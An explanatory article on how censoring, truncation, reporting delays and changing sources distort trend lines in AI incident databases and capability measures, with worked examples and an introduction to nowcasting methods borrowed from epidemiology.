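# Selection effects and right-censoring in AI capability and incident trend lines

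## How can the way data are gathered bend a trend line?

The shape of a trend line depends on both what happened and how the data were collected. A selection effect is a distortion that arises because whether something enters the data depends on the quantity being studied. In right-censoring, a case is in the data, but the analyst has only a lower bound because its event had not happened by the last observation or its value is above what the instrument can measure. Either defect can make a steady process look as if it is speeding up, or make one that is speeding up look steady.

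Many claims about the pace of AI are based on trend lines. Researchers plot the number of harmful incidents per year, the days between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack on it, and the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. People infer acceleration from all of these charts, sometimes correctly.

### A steady process with an accelerating chart

In an invented catalogue of software flaws, vendors disclose 100 flaws on 1 January of each year from 2021 to 2025. Attackers eventually exploit 40 of each year's flaws: ten after 6 months, ten after 18, ten after 30 and ten after 42. The average delay from disclosure to exploitation is therefore 24 months for every year. At the end of 2025, an analyst groups the flaws into cohorts by year of disclosure and averages the delays of the exploits seen so far in each cohort.

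| Year of disclosure | Months of follow-up | Exploits seen so far | Average delay among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 60 | 40 | 24 months |
| 2022 | 48 | 40 | 24 months |
| 2023 | 36 | 30 | 18 months |
| 2024 | 24 | 20 | 12 months |
| 2025 | 12 | 10 | 6 months |

Attackers did not get faster, although the last column makes them look four times faster over three years. The 2025 cohort has had only 12 months of follow-up (time under observation), so the only exploits visible so far are those that took 6 months, and the slower ones are still to come.

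Other charts from the same records, all of which are correct, look different. Exploits per cohort fall from 40 to 10, as though attackers were losing interest. Counting exploits by the year in which they happened instead gives totals of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 40. This fourfold rise appears because the catalogue contains no flaws from before 2021, whose exploits would have raised the totals for the early years.

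### Selection effects, censoring and truncation

*The Statistical Analysis of Doubly Truncated Data* (de Uña-Álvarez, Moreira and Crujeiras, 2022) explains that when the chance event that excludes cases is unrelated to the variables of interest, standard methods still work and the analyst merely has a smaller sample. A trend line can mislead, however, when a case's chance of being recorded depends on its date. If AI systems caused 200 harmful incidents every year, and journalists covered 20% of them in 2022 but 60% in 2026 because the public had become more interested, a database built from press coverage would show 40 incidents for 2022 and 120 for 2026. The recorded count would triple because coverage grew, even though the number of incidents stayed the same.

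Censoring and truncation are narrower terms. A censored case is in the dataset with part of its information missing, while a truncated case is not in the dataset. *Censoring, truncation and filtering in statistical models based on counting processes* (Andersen, Borgan and colleagues, 1988) describes censoring as incomplete sampling from a complete distribution, and truncation as complete sampling from an incomplete one. It traces the first systematic use of the terms to the statistician Anders Hald in 1949.

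*Survival Analysis*, a standard textbook by Klein and Moeschberger, defines a lifetime as right-censored when all anyone knows is that the individual is still alive at a given time. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studies how long security flaws survive in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and treats a flaw as right-censored if it has no fix by the end of the study. AI capability tests produce the other kind of right-censoring, in which the true value is above the range the test can measure. An AI agent's time horizon is the human completion time of tasks at which evaluators predict it will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. If the longest tasks in a test take a skilled person 20 hours and a new agent completes nearly all of them, its time horizon is above 20 hours, but the test cannot show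 how far above.

Under right-truncation, a case enters the data only if its event has already happened and been recorded. The textbook's example is a set of 258 adults infected with the AIDS virus through blood transfusions and 37 infected children, all of whom had developed AIDS by 30 June 1986. People who had the virus but had not developed AIDS by that day are absent, so the slow cases are missing. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI systems, is truncated in the same way by reporting delay, the time from an event to its publication or entry. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists among the new entries between May and July 2026 a 2021 arrest in Maryland in which police allegedly relied on a mistaken facial-recognition lead. If an incident from June 2026 takes equally long to surface, it will not appear in the database before 2031.

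Left-truncation affects the start of a record, where events from before recording began are missing or carry a later date. Klein and Moeschberger illustrate it with the ages at death of 462 residents of Channing House, a retirement centre in California. Anyone who died young never moved in, so an analysis that ignores this overstates how long people live. A researcher who tried to learn how long AI chatbot services last by starting in 2025 and following every service then online would make the same mistake, because the study would miss services that opened in 2023 and closed within a year.

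Some flaws in the Linux kernel appear to be newer than they are. When project leader Linus Torvalds moved the code to the version-control system Git in April 2005, he left out the older records, writing "I'm not bothering with the full history, even though we have it." Przymus and colleagues found that many kernel flaws trace back to that initial import. A flaw from the 1990s therefore appears to date from 2005, which makes its lifetime look shorter than it was.

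### The same facts, censored or truncated

Whether slow cases are censored or truncated depends on which list the analyst starts from. If the analyst follows all the flaws that vendors disclosed in 2025, the flaws that nobody has exploited yet stay in the data as right-censored cases. If the analyst instead starts from a catalogue of exploited flaws and looks up when each was disclosed, the unexploited flaws are missing and the data are right-truncated. In the invented example, the full list for 2025 has ten flaws exploited 6 months after disclosure and 90 not yet exploited. The catalogue has only the ten, so an analyst can't tell from it that 6 months might be unusually quick.

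A single spreadsheet filter that removes unfinished cases can turn the better list into the worse one. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) note in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* that excluding right-censored cases is equivalent to right-truncating the data. In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) simulated 1,000 cases with settings that censor about 31% of them on average. The true median waiting time was 25. Completed cases alone gave a median of 22.06, while Kaplan–Meier estimation, which includes censored cases for as long as they were observed, gave 25.09. The error was larger for long waits, which are the most likely to be censored. The true 75th percentile was 35.37, but completed cases alone gave 30.42.

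Truncated data are harder to correct. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021), a review of methods, shows that if the population includes delays longer than any the sample could contain, an analyst cannot estimate from the data what share of cases have those longer delays. Ten exploits in the first year are consistent with attackers never exploiting the other 90 flaws, and also with their exploiting 30 more. An analyst can assume a mathematical curve for the delays and extend it past the data, but a curve that fits the observed range well may still be badly wrong beyond it.

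The same review shows how truncation creates a trend. In a sample of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020, those whose symptoms began on 20 March must have died in less than 16 days, and those whose symptoms began on 31 March in less than 5. The later group will show a shorter average time to death even if the disease never changed.

Charniga and colleagues note that truncation has the largest effect in a growing epidemic, because recent cases, which are visible only if their delays were short, make up more of the data. In the invented catalogue, with 100 disclosures every year, the average delay across all the exploits seen by the end of 2025 is 19.7 months, against a true average of 24. If disclosures had doubled every year instead, with attackers keeping the same timetable, it would be 14.1 months. Growth in the number of cases can therefore make delays appear to shorten when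 they haven't.

### Event date and report date

Every entry in an incident list has at least two dates. The event date is when the incident happened, and the report date is when somebody published it or entered it in a database. Charts that use event dates are distorted in different ways from charts that use report dates.

A chart by report date is complete as soon as the month ends, but it reflects the work of reporters and editors as well as the events. Atherton gives Kosovo as an example. Reports of AI-generated media around an election there prompted a closer look at the local press and then a search through older coverage. The resulting entries form a surge in mid-2026 when charted by report date, but spread from August 2025 to May 2026 when charted by event date. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. *Bayesian back-calculation and nowcasting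 for line list data during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes the same problem in epidemiology, where counts by report date carry artificial noise that blurs the underlying curve.

A chart by event date puts each incident where it belongs, but its latest stretch is always too low, because some reports have yet to arrive. Altmejd, Rocklöv and Wallin (2020), in *Nowcasting Covid-19 statistics reported with delay*, describe what this did in Sweden. At the peak of the first wave, people believed that deaths were levelling out at around 60 a day. More than two weeks later, once the reports were in, the figure for those days was close to 120. The Swedish Public Health Agency knew about the delay and ended its trend line ten days before the latest date, but it went on drawing bars for those ten days, and the bars sloped down. (Nowcasting, the remedy in the paper's title, means estimating the final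 count for a recent period from the part reported so far.)

Incomplete recent data can hide a real acceleration in a chart of counts, just as they can create a false one in a chart of waiting times. Suppose incidents double every year, from 100 to 200 to 400, but only half of the last year's reports have arrived. The chart shows 100, 200 and 200, and growth seems to have stopped. In the invented catalogue, the missing exploits made attackers look both faster and less active.

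### Doubling time and the log scale

Claims of acceleration usually concern growth rates. A quantity that grows exponentially follows N(t) = N₀ × e^(rt), where N₀ is its starting value and r is its growth rate. Its logarithm, ln N(t) = ln N₀ + rt, is a straight line with slope r. Its doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r. A count that grows exponentially from 100 to 400 in two years has r = ln 4 / 2 ≈ 0.69 per year and doubles every year.

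Exponential growth curves upward on an ordinary axis even when the growth rate is constant. On a log scale, the line bends upward only if the growth rate rises and the doubling time shrinks. People call both patterns acceleration, so it helps to check which one a claim means.

On a log scale, incomplete recording changes the slope of a trend line only if the share of incidents recorded changes over time. Suppose a database records a share p(t) of the N(t) incidents that occur. Its count is p(t) × N(t), and the logarithm of that is ln p(t) + ln N(t), so the slope on the chart is the growth rate of incidents plus the growth rate of the share recorded. A database that always records 20% of incidents gives a count five times too low but the correct doubling time. If the share climbs from 20% to 40% over two years while incidents also double, the count quadruples, and the doubling time appears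 to be 12 months instead of 24.

A constant reporting delay does not change the slope either, since it only shifts an exponential curve to the right, but it does distort ratios. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* describes an epidemic that doubles every two weeks, with deaths reported three weeks after cases. Dividing deaths by cases then understates the fatality risk by a factor of 2^(3/2), or about 2.8. Rapid growth in disclosures will similarly lower the share of disclosed software flaws that attackers have exploited.

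A new data source can produce a step in a trend line. In February 2024 the Linux kernel project began to assign its own CVE numbers, the software industry's standard identifiers for known vulnerabilities. According to Przymus and colleagues, it issued roughly ten times as many as outside bodies had before. The project's rule is to number anything that fixes a weakness, so the definition widened when the source changed. Suppose the flow was level before the change and level after it. An analyst who draws a line from two years before the change to two years after it gets a growth rate of r = ln 10 / 4 ≈ 0.58 per year, a doubling time of about 14 months. A monthly plot would show two flat stretches with a jump between them.

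### Which way each defect bends the line

A record, such as the best score any AI model has achieved so far, tends to rise with the number of candidates tested, even if the candidates are no better. For example, the best of nine random scores between 0 and 100 averages 90, while a single score averages 50.

| How the data were gathered | What the chart shows | False impression |
|---|---|---|
| Counts by event date, with recent reports still to come | A dip in the latest months | Slowdown, or growth that has stopped |
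| Counts by report date, while editors clear a backlog | A jump, then a fall once the backlog is gone | Acceleration, then slowdown |
| Waiting times from completed cases only | Shorter waits in recent cohorts | Acceleration |
| Best result so far, from a growing number of candidates | A rising record | Progress, or faster progress |
| A new source or a wider definition | A step up to a new level | Acceleration |
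| A rising share of events recorded | A slope that is too steep | Faster growth than the real rate |
| Recording that starts partway through | Early counts that are too low | Growth from almost nothing |
| A test with too few hard tasks | Top scores that bunch together | Slowdown |

Several of these effects can act on one series at once, and they may cancel. Suppose 200 incidents happen each year, the share that the press eventually covers doubles from 20% in the first year to 40% in the second, and half of the second year's reports have not yet reached the database. The database then shows 40 incidents in both years. This flat line matches the true trend only by coincidence, and when the late reports arrive, the second year's count rises to 80.

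## Do AI incident databases show that harm is accelerating?

AI incident databases show that recorded harm is rising quickly, but they can't show whether harm itself is accelerating. The most widely quoted count, from the AI Incident Database (AIID), was first published as 123 incidents for 2023 and 362 for 2025. The count depends on what AI systems do, but also on how many people use them, how much journalists write about their failures, and how hard a small group of editors and volunteers looks for incidents. An increase in any of these will raise the count.

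### How an event becomes an entry

Three public collections supply most of the figures people quote. Volunteers and editors have built the AIID since 2020, mainly from news articles. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which automatically collects news in many languages. AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, began in 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI.

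*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an event must pass before it appears in an incident database. Suppose police arrest the wrong person because facial-recognition software produced a false match. Someone has to notice the harm (detection) and find out that the software, not a mistaken witness, caused it (attribution). A record such as a court file has to exist and survive (recording), and it has to reach somebody who will publish it (disclosure and reporting). The database then has to pick up the report (capture), and the event has to fit its definition of an incident (scope).

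An event enters the database only if it passes all six filters, so the probabilities multiply. If an event has a 60% chance of passing each filter, about 5% of events are recorded. If each chance rises to 70%, about 12% are. The database would then grow 2.5 times as fast even if the amount of harm AI systems cause stayed the same, and the change in any single filter would be too small for anyone to notice.

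Some harms are much more likely than others to enter a database. Mengesha and colleagues contrast an American chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The chatbot will almost certainly get an entry, while the credit model may run for years and then disappear without anyone having identified the problem. Companies do little to fill such gaps. The AIID began tagging official responses to incidents in the hope of adding details from developers and deployers, but *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the database has recorded very few. The EU and California require developers to report some serious incidents to the authorities, though not to the public.

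Incidents can also be attributed to AI when it wasn't involved. In Atherton's list of the entries that AIID editors added in mid-2026, dozens of titles include "purported" or "purportedly" because nobody has established that AI made the image or voice in question. As people suspect AI more readily, more fakes made without AI will be added to the database.

The three collections differ most in how they capture reports. Mengesha and colleagues report that the AIID had received 5,866 submissions when they wrote, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submitted articles they happened to read, although some run keyword alerts. Human editors then decide which submissions count as incidents. With so few people involved, one contributor who starts or stops searching can change the yearly total.

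AIM takes clusters of articles from a commercial news platform and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to an incident) and unrelated news. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when the AIID held 1,460 incidents. Part of the difference arises because AIM processes articles in four-day windows. If newspapers cover a death in March, the family's lawsuit in April and the court hearing in June, AIM may record three incidents. Its count therefore tends to rise when the press covers a story for longer.

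AIAAIC includes controversies as well as incidents. *Technical AI Ethics* (Ngo, 2023) takes examples from it, including the creation of Midjourney, an image generator that critics faulted over copyright, jobs and privacy. The AIID defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, so a product launch that only attracts criticism would be harder to include.

### What three months of new entries contain

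Between May and July 2026, AIID editors created 148 new incident IDs. Atherton's roundup gives the date of nearly every incident, so readers can count how many of them happened in those three months.

| Date of the incident | New IDs |
|---|---|
| May to July 2026 | 56 |
| January to April 2026 | 35 |
| 2025 | 41 |
| 2020 to 2024 | 12 |
| No date given | 4 |

Only 56 of the 148 new entries (38%) describe incidents from the period in which editors added them. Multiplying all 148 by four gives 592 incidents a year, 64% more than the 362 for 2025. Multiplying only the 56 by four gives 224, which is 38% fewer. Neither estimate is sound, because the higher one includes old cases that editors had only just reached and the lower one omits cases that nobody has reported or processed yet. Atherton notes, for example, that several incidents involving AI agents at the end of July missed the cutoff for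 the roundup.

Of the 56 recent incidents, 28 are from May, 13 from June and 15 from July. The May count is higher partly because it includes eight incidents from Kosovo, where Atherton had searched the local press. Without them, the monthly counts are 20, 13 and 15. Reporting delays could easily account for the rest of the drop.

The Kosovo search also affected the mix of harms. It contributed to a group of 15 IDs, seven of them for incidents before May. Fourteen of the 15 are in the roundup's category for political and civic influence operations, which has 25 entries and is the second largest after scams and impersonation (27). Without those 14, it would have 11 entries, the same number as the chatbot harms category and the AI agents and cybersecurity category each have.

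Even the event dates involve some judgement. A catfishing campaign that targeted a Welsh teenager for four years is dated 13 July 2026, so it counts among the 56. Two unrelated entries are dated 1 January 2020, which looks like a placeholder for an unknown date.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a page on reporting lag, which its *Apps and Summaries* describes as the gap between an incident's date and the publication of its first report. This measure leaves out a second delay, between the first report and the creation of an incident ID in the database. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI), *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the median reporting lag at just one day for incidents since 2021. Yet the AIID did not add a Kosovo deepfake from August 2025 until mid-2026. Corrections for incidents missing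 from recent counts have to allow for both delays.

### The same year in different editions

Stanford University's annual AI Index publishes a widely reproduced chart of incidents per year, based on AIID data. The chart starts in 2012, eight years before the database opened, so it must count incidents by the date they happened. The latest year is therefore incomplete when each edition appears, and the totals for earlier years keep growing as older incidents are added.

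In the 2024 edition of the AI Index, *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2024) reported 123 incidents for 2023, up 32.3% on 2022. In the next edition, *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2025) reported 233 for 2024, "a 56.4% increase from 2023", which implies a 2023 total of about 149 rather than 123. The AIID had apparently added about 26 incidents to 2023 between editions, an increase of 21%. Totals for past years can change, according to a footnote in the 2025 edition. *Responsible AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026) then reported 362 incidents for 2025, against 233 for 2024.

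| Edition | Latest year | Year before | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 123 for 2023 | 93 for 2022 (implied) | 32.3% |
| 2025 | 233 for 2024 | 149 for 2023 (implied) | 56.4% |
| 2026 | 362 for 2025 | 233 for 2024 | 55% (calculated) |

Growth in 2024 was 56% measured against the revised total for 2023, and 89% measured against the total that the Index first printed. The higher figure is arguably fairer because it compares counts taken equally long after the years they cover, as long as the Index takes its data at about the same time each year. The lower figure understates growth because it compares a fresh count for 2024 with a count for 2023 that had an extra year for incidents to be added.

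The 2026 edition gives 233 incidents for 2024, the same as the 2025 edition, even though a footnote again says that totals for past years change. The AIID was still finding incidents from 2024, since Atherton's list for mid-2026 contains four. The 55% growth for 2025 therefore seems to compare two first counts, while the 32.3% and 56.4% in the rows above it compare a first count with a revised one. If the 2024 total had grown by 21% after a year, as the 2023 total did, it would have reached about 282, and growth in 2025 would have been 28%.

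Taken at face value, the three editions suggest that growth jumped from 32% to 56% and then held steady. Using first counts alone, growth slowed from 89% in 2024 to 55% in 2025. But the yearly increase in first counts rose from 110 incidents to 129, so the line on an ordinary chart would get steeper. Someone could honestly describe the same database as showing acceleration, steady growth or deceleration. I would not put much weight on any of these descriptions because there are only two or three growth rates to compare.

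### A change of source

The AI Index's 2023 edition used AIAAIC, and in it Ngo reported 260 incidents and controversies for 2021, 26 times as many as in 2012. Ngo left out 2022 because AIAAIC takes a long time to vet submissions before adding them fully, so including that year would have created a false dip at the end of the chart. The next edition switched to the AIID, whose implied total for 2022 was 93. Joining the two series would make incidents appear to fall by 64% from 2021 to 2022, when chatbots and image generators were reaching the public.

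Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) still shows traces of the old source. It republishes the AIID series under a title that fits AIAAIC, and illustrates the series with two examples from Ngo's chapter. The update, *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), keeps "controversies" in its title.

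Both databases also opened long after their charts begin, so people had to reconstruct the early years from old coverage. Ngo and Reuel each note that older incidents may be underreported. Missing early incidents would make growth claims overstate the increase, including Reuel's claim that incidents have grown more than twentyfold since 2013. With 123 incidents in 2023, a twentyfold rise implies about six in 2013, and adding a dozen missing cases to that year would cut the increase to about sevenfold.

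Terrorism researchers have faced the same difficulty for longer. The Global Terrorism Database, maintained by START, a University of Maryland centre, covers attacks since 1970, but four organisations collected the data in turn. Pinkerton, a private security company, collected it up to 1997. Other teams covered the periods from 1998 and from April 2008, and START took over collection in late 2011, using software to sift a much larger volume of news. Recorded attacks then rose steeply, but wars in Iraq and Syria were also producing more attacks in those years. START warns users that differences in attack counts before and after these changes may partly reflect how each team worked. Comparisons within one collection period are safer, and AI researchers could make them too if incident databases published the dates of their changes in method.

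### More use or more harm per use

Even a perfect record of every incident would leave open whether AI systems were becoming more dangerous. That depends on exposure, the amount of use that could produce an event. The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

If use triples, harm per use halves and the share of incidents that are recorded doubles, the database will show three times as many incidents. Readers couldn't tell from the chart that total harm had risen by half or that the systems had become safer per use.

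Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these quantities for one harm: chatbots encouraging suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage it. They estimate how many conversations about suicide or self-harm between Americans and chatbots ended this way in 2024 and in 2025. They start with ChatGPT's weekly users, count the roughly 18% who live in the United States, and use shares of web traffic to add users of other chatbots. This gives about 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI has said that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers apply that rate to American users of all chatbots. They then use OpenAI's own evaluations to estimate the share of bad replies, at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

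| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching AIM entries, before cleaning | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Bad replies per 100 such conversations | 60 | 33 | Down 44% |

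The number of database entries rose several times faster than the estimated harm. The content of the entries explains some of the gap. Of the 12 AIID entries for 2025, six concern individual people, three describe safety tests in which researchers elicited bad replies, and three are composite stories about a wider pattern, including one about OpenAI's statement on users at risk. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composite stories from AIM's 77 entries, three incidents remained, compared with one for 2024.

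The estimated fall in harm per conversation is less certain than the mismatch between the databases. It depends almost entirely on OpenAI's grading of its own updated models and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace. If the share of bad replies had stayed at 60%, there would have been 7.2 million bad conversations in 2025, and harm would have grown exactly as fast as use. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in their estimates, they gave 59% weight to rising use with falling harm per use, 10% to both rising, and 32% to cases too close to call.

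Self-driving cars have a better measure of exposure because California requires companies to report the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues found that incident counts there were flat, while the rate per mile appeared to fall. Exposure to deliberate misuse is harder to measure because criminals don't disclose how many scams they attempt, and failed attempts are rarely counted. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that they could not classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

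### A blog post becomes a study

Newspapers have nonetheless reported a trend in deepfake scams. Abraham and colleagues describe a 2026 AIID blog post in which Atherton wrote, "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham and colleagues, who include AIID founder Sean McGregor, take this as a sign of how much the public wants such judgements and of the responsibility that comes with making them.

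The blog post may well be right that deepfakes are the default in fraud, but a collection of reported cases can't establish this because it doesn't show what share of all fraud uses them. Atherton is more cautious in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), a *TIME* article, saying that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny and that reporting worldwide captures only a fraction of the harm people experience.

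### Evidence that part of the rise is real

Growing press interest in AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the rise in reported incidents, because it should have increased reports of every kind of harm, and some have fallen. Researchers at MIT and their partners run a tracker that uses a language model to sort AIID incidents by type of harm, cause and severity. Using its data, Booth reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while harms from people's interactions with chatbots rose. Malicious use, mainly scams and disinformation, has grown eightfold since 2022.

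The tracker's page in the MIT AI Risk Repository reports shares instead of counts. The share of incidents that involve fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and the share due to systems that lacked capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. Shares are useful here because they stay the same when a change affects every type of harm by the same proportion, such as when editors find twice as many incidents of every kind.

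Journalists don't cover every kind of harm equally, though. A newspaper that has run ten stories about biased hiring software may prefer one about a cloned voice, which would raise fraud's share of recorded incidents even if fraud hadn't become more common. The tracker has the same bias because it uses AIID data. It also adds errors, since its language model sometimes disagrees with experts, and its developers advise treating the patterns as indicative.

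Abraham and colleagues test the press explanation more directly for deepfakes. They fitted a statistical model to 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The model adjusts for public attention, measured by worldwide Google searches for "deepfake", and for exposure, measured by the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. The adjusted level of incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed higher for the next 43 months. The result held when they varied the model's main settings.

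This is decent evidence that more than publicity caused the increase in deepfake incidents. It is weaker evidence of acceleration, because the adjusted series is nearly flat after the step. The adjustments are also rough. Popularity on GitHub is a poor guide to commercial apps, and Google searches don't measure how hard AIID contributors were looking. If an editor searched an overlooked country's press, as happened with Kosovo, the incidents found would still appear as extra harm.

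AIM and the AIID both show a sharp rise, which Stanford HAI presents as a consistent finding from two databases that work differently. AIM peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. The agreement is some evidence that the rise is real, since AIM is automated and doesn't depend on the AIID's volunteers. But both databases rely on the news, and Mengesha and colleagues think the databases' sources overlap substantially, so a surge of press interest would raise both counts.

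A survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey provides a check that doesn't depend on news coverage. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% said their organisations had experienced AI incidents. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. More incidents per affected organisation would be a real increase, but the evidence comes from a small part of the sample and depends on managers' willingness to admit incidents. The survey also misses most of the scams and harm to private individuals that the AIID records.

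Incident counts can also understate an increase. The AIID combines reports about the same event into one entry, however many people it affects. After an update to the chatbot Grok in late December 2025, users made sexualised images of real women and children with it, at a rate of 6,700 an hour by one estimate that Booth cites. A database could count all of this as one incident or a handful, and also count a single fake photograph of a lost dog as one. Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and data from the platforms themselves for harms this common. Once a type of harm becomes routine, it also stops being news, so its incident count may level off or fall while the harm keeps growing.

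## Can incomplete recent counts be corrected?

Analysts can correct recent counts for reports that haven't arrived yet, if reports keep arriving at the same pace. Epidemiologists have used this technique, nowcasting, since the 1980s, and Abraham and colleagues applied it to the AIID in 2026. Nowcasting can remove a false dip at the end of a chart, but the corrected counts still omit events that nobody ever reports.

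### The reporting triangle

Suppose 100 incidents happen in each quarter of 2025, and all of them eventually enter a database. Editors add 40 of each quarter's incidents in the same quarter, 30 in the next, 15 in the one after that, and the last 15 a quarter later. At the end of the year, an analyst sorts the entries by the quarter of the incident and the delay before entry.

| Quarter of event | No delay | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | Total so far |
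|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 40 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 100 |
| April to June | 40 | 30 | 15 | | 85 |
| July to September | 40 | 30 | | | 70 |
| October to December | 40 | | | | 40 |

Epidemiologists call this a reporting triangle, after the shape of the filled cells. The totals fall by 60% over the year even though incidents were steady. To correct them, the analyst needs G(d), the share of incidents that enter the database within a delay of d quarters. The estimate of the final count is then:

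final count = count so far / G(d)

Here G(0) is 40%, G(1) is 70%, G(2) is 85% and G(3) is 100%. Dividing 85 by 0.85, 70 by 0.70 and 40 by 0.40 gives 100 each time, so the decline disappears.

The analyst has to estimate G(d) from the triangle. Three quarters have counts at both no delay and a delay of one quarter, and their combined total grew from 120 to 210, or 1.75 times. Over the next step, the combined total for two quarters grew from 140 to 170 (1.21 times), and over the last, the count for one quarter grew from 85 to 100 (1.18 times). Multiplying the three growth factors gives 2.5, so a count with no delay is an estimated 1/2.5, or 40%, of the final one. Insurers call this the chain ladder method. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, built a version of it for public health agencies, which often leave recent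 data uncorrected or cut it off.

The data on delays are also right-truncated, because the most recent quarters can contribute only quick reports. Dividing the 160 incidents that arrived without delay by all 295 in the triangle therefore gives an estimate of G(0) that is too high, 54%. With that estimate, the nowcast for the last quarter would be 74 instead of 100.

### Why the newest estimate is the least certain

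Dividing by a small share magnifies any error. In the last quarter of the example, every entry counts as 2.5 incidents. If each of the 100 incidents independently had a 40% chance of being entered immediately, the count would typically differ from 40 by about 5, and the nowcast would differ from 100 by about 12. For the April to June quarter, which has 85% of its incidents entered, the typical error in the nowcast is about 4.

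Uncertainty grows quickly as counts become more recent. Harris (2022), in *Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays*, reconstructed what New York City's health department could have known about COVID-19 on 26 September 2020. The department had 456 cases for 21 September but only 11 for 26 September, so its chart ended in a steep fall. Harris estimated that the city reported 87% of cases within five days of the test and 4.1% on the same day.

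| Date of test | Reported by 26 September | Nowcast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | 456 | 524 | 507 to 542 |
| 26 September | 11 | 269 | 194 to 440 |

The city eventually reported 513 cases for 21 September, close to the nowcast. The interval for the newest day is wide, with an upper end more than double its lower end. Even so, the nowcasts showed that most of the apparent fall was not real and that cases were surging.

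### Insurance claims and AIDS cases

Nowcasting began in insurance, according to *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* (McGough, Johansson and colleagues, 2020). Insurers have to estimate how many accidents have happened that policyholders haven't yet claimed for. In the 1980s, researchers applied the same idea to counting AIDS cases.

By 31 March 1987, the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) had reported 33,350 AIDS cases. Harris (1987), in *Delay in Reporting Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)*, estimated that doctors had diagnosed 42,670 by then, so more than a fifth were missing from the official count. About 70% of cases took at least two months to reach the CDC, and about 5% took more than three years. Missing reports make recent growth look slower than it is, but even after correction, the epidemic's doubling time lengthened from about 6 months in 1982 to 15 or 16 months in 1986,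 so much of the slowdown was real.

The correction also depends on the longest delay the analyst allows for. The CDC's later adjustments assumed that no report took more than 61 months. Cooley, Hamill and colleagues estimated that 5.9% of reports took longer (*The assumption of no long reporting delays may result in underestimates*, 1993). Ignoring these reports lowered the estimated total by 6.2% and made the epidemic curve too flat.

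### Bayesian nowcasts

The chain ladder method produces a single number for each period, while Bayesian methods produce a range of plausible values by treating every empty cell of the triangle as unknown. The model assumes that the expected count in a cell depends on how many events happened in that period and the share of them reported after that delay. The filled cells narrow down the plausible values of both. The computer then draws thousands of plausible combinations of the two and simulates the empty cells for each one. *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) uses a negative binomial distribution for this step, which allows counts to vary more than they would if events were independent. Adding the simulated cells to the reports already received gives thousands of possible totals, and their spread shows the uncertainty.

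McGough and colleagues added a link between each week's total and the previous week's. They tested their model on dengue fever in Puerto Rico, where only about 4% of cases were recorded in the week symptoms began. An older Bayesian method without the link could produce estimates for only 55% of weeks, because it needed at least one report. With no reports, the simplest method would always estimate zero. The new model gave an estimate for every week, and its 95% intervals contained the eventual count 87% of the time.

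For influenza-like illness in the United States, the older method's best guesses were slightly more accurate than the new model's, but its intervals were so narrow that they never contained the eventual count. A nowcast with narrow intervals can therefore be badly overconfident. The new model's 95% intervals were too wide and contained the eventual count every time.

Weeks without reports are a problem for AI data too, because many kinds of AI incident are rare. The link between neighbouring weeks is harder to apply to AI, because one incident doesn't usually cause the next the way one week's infections cause the next week's. Use of AI systems may still change gradually enough to justify some smoothing, although smoothing could also blur a real jump after the release of a new tool.

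### Testing a nowcast on old data

A nowcast is a prediction that analysts can check later. They can also test a method on past data if they have old vintages, which are copies of the series as it stood on earlier dates. They take last year's copy, nowcast its latest months using only the data in it, and compare the results with today's counts for the same months.

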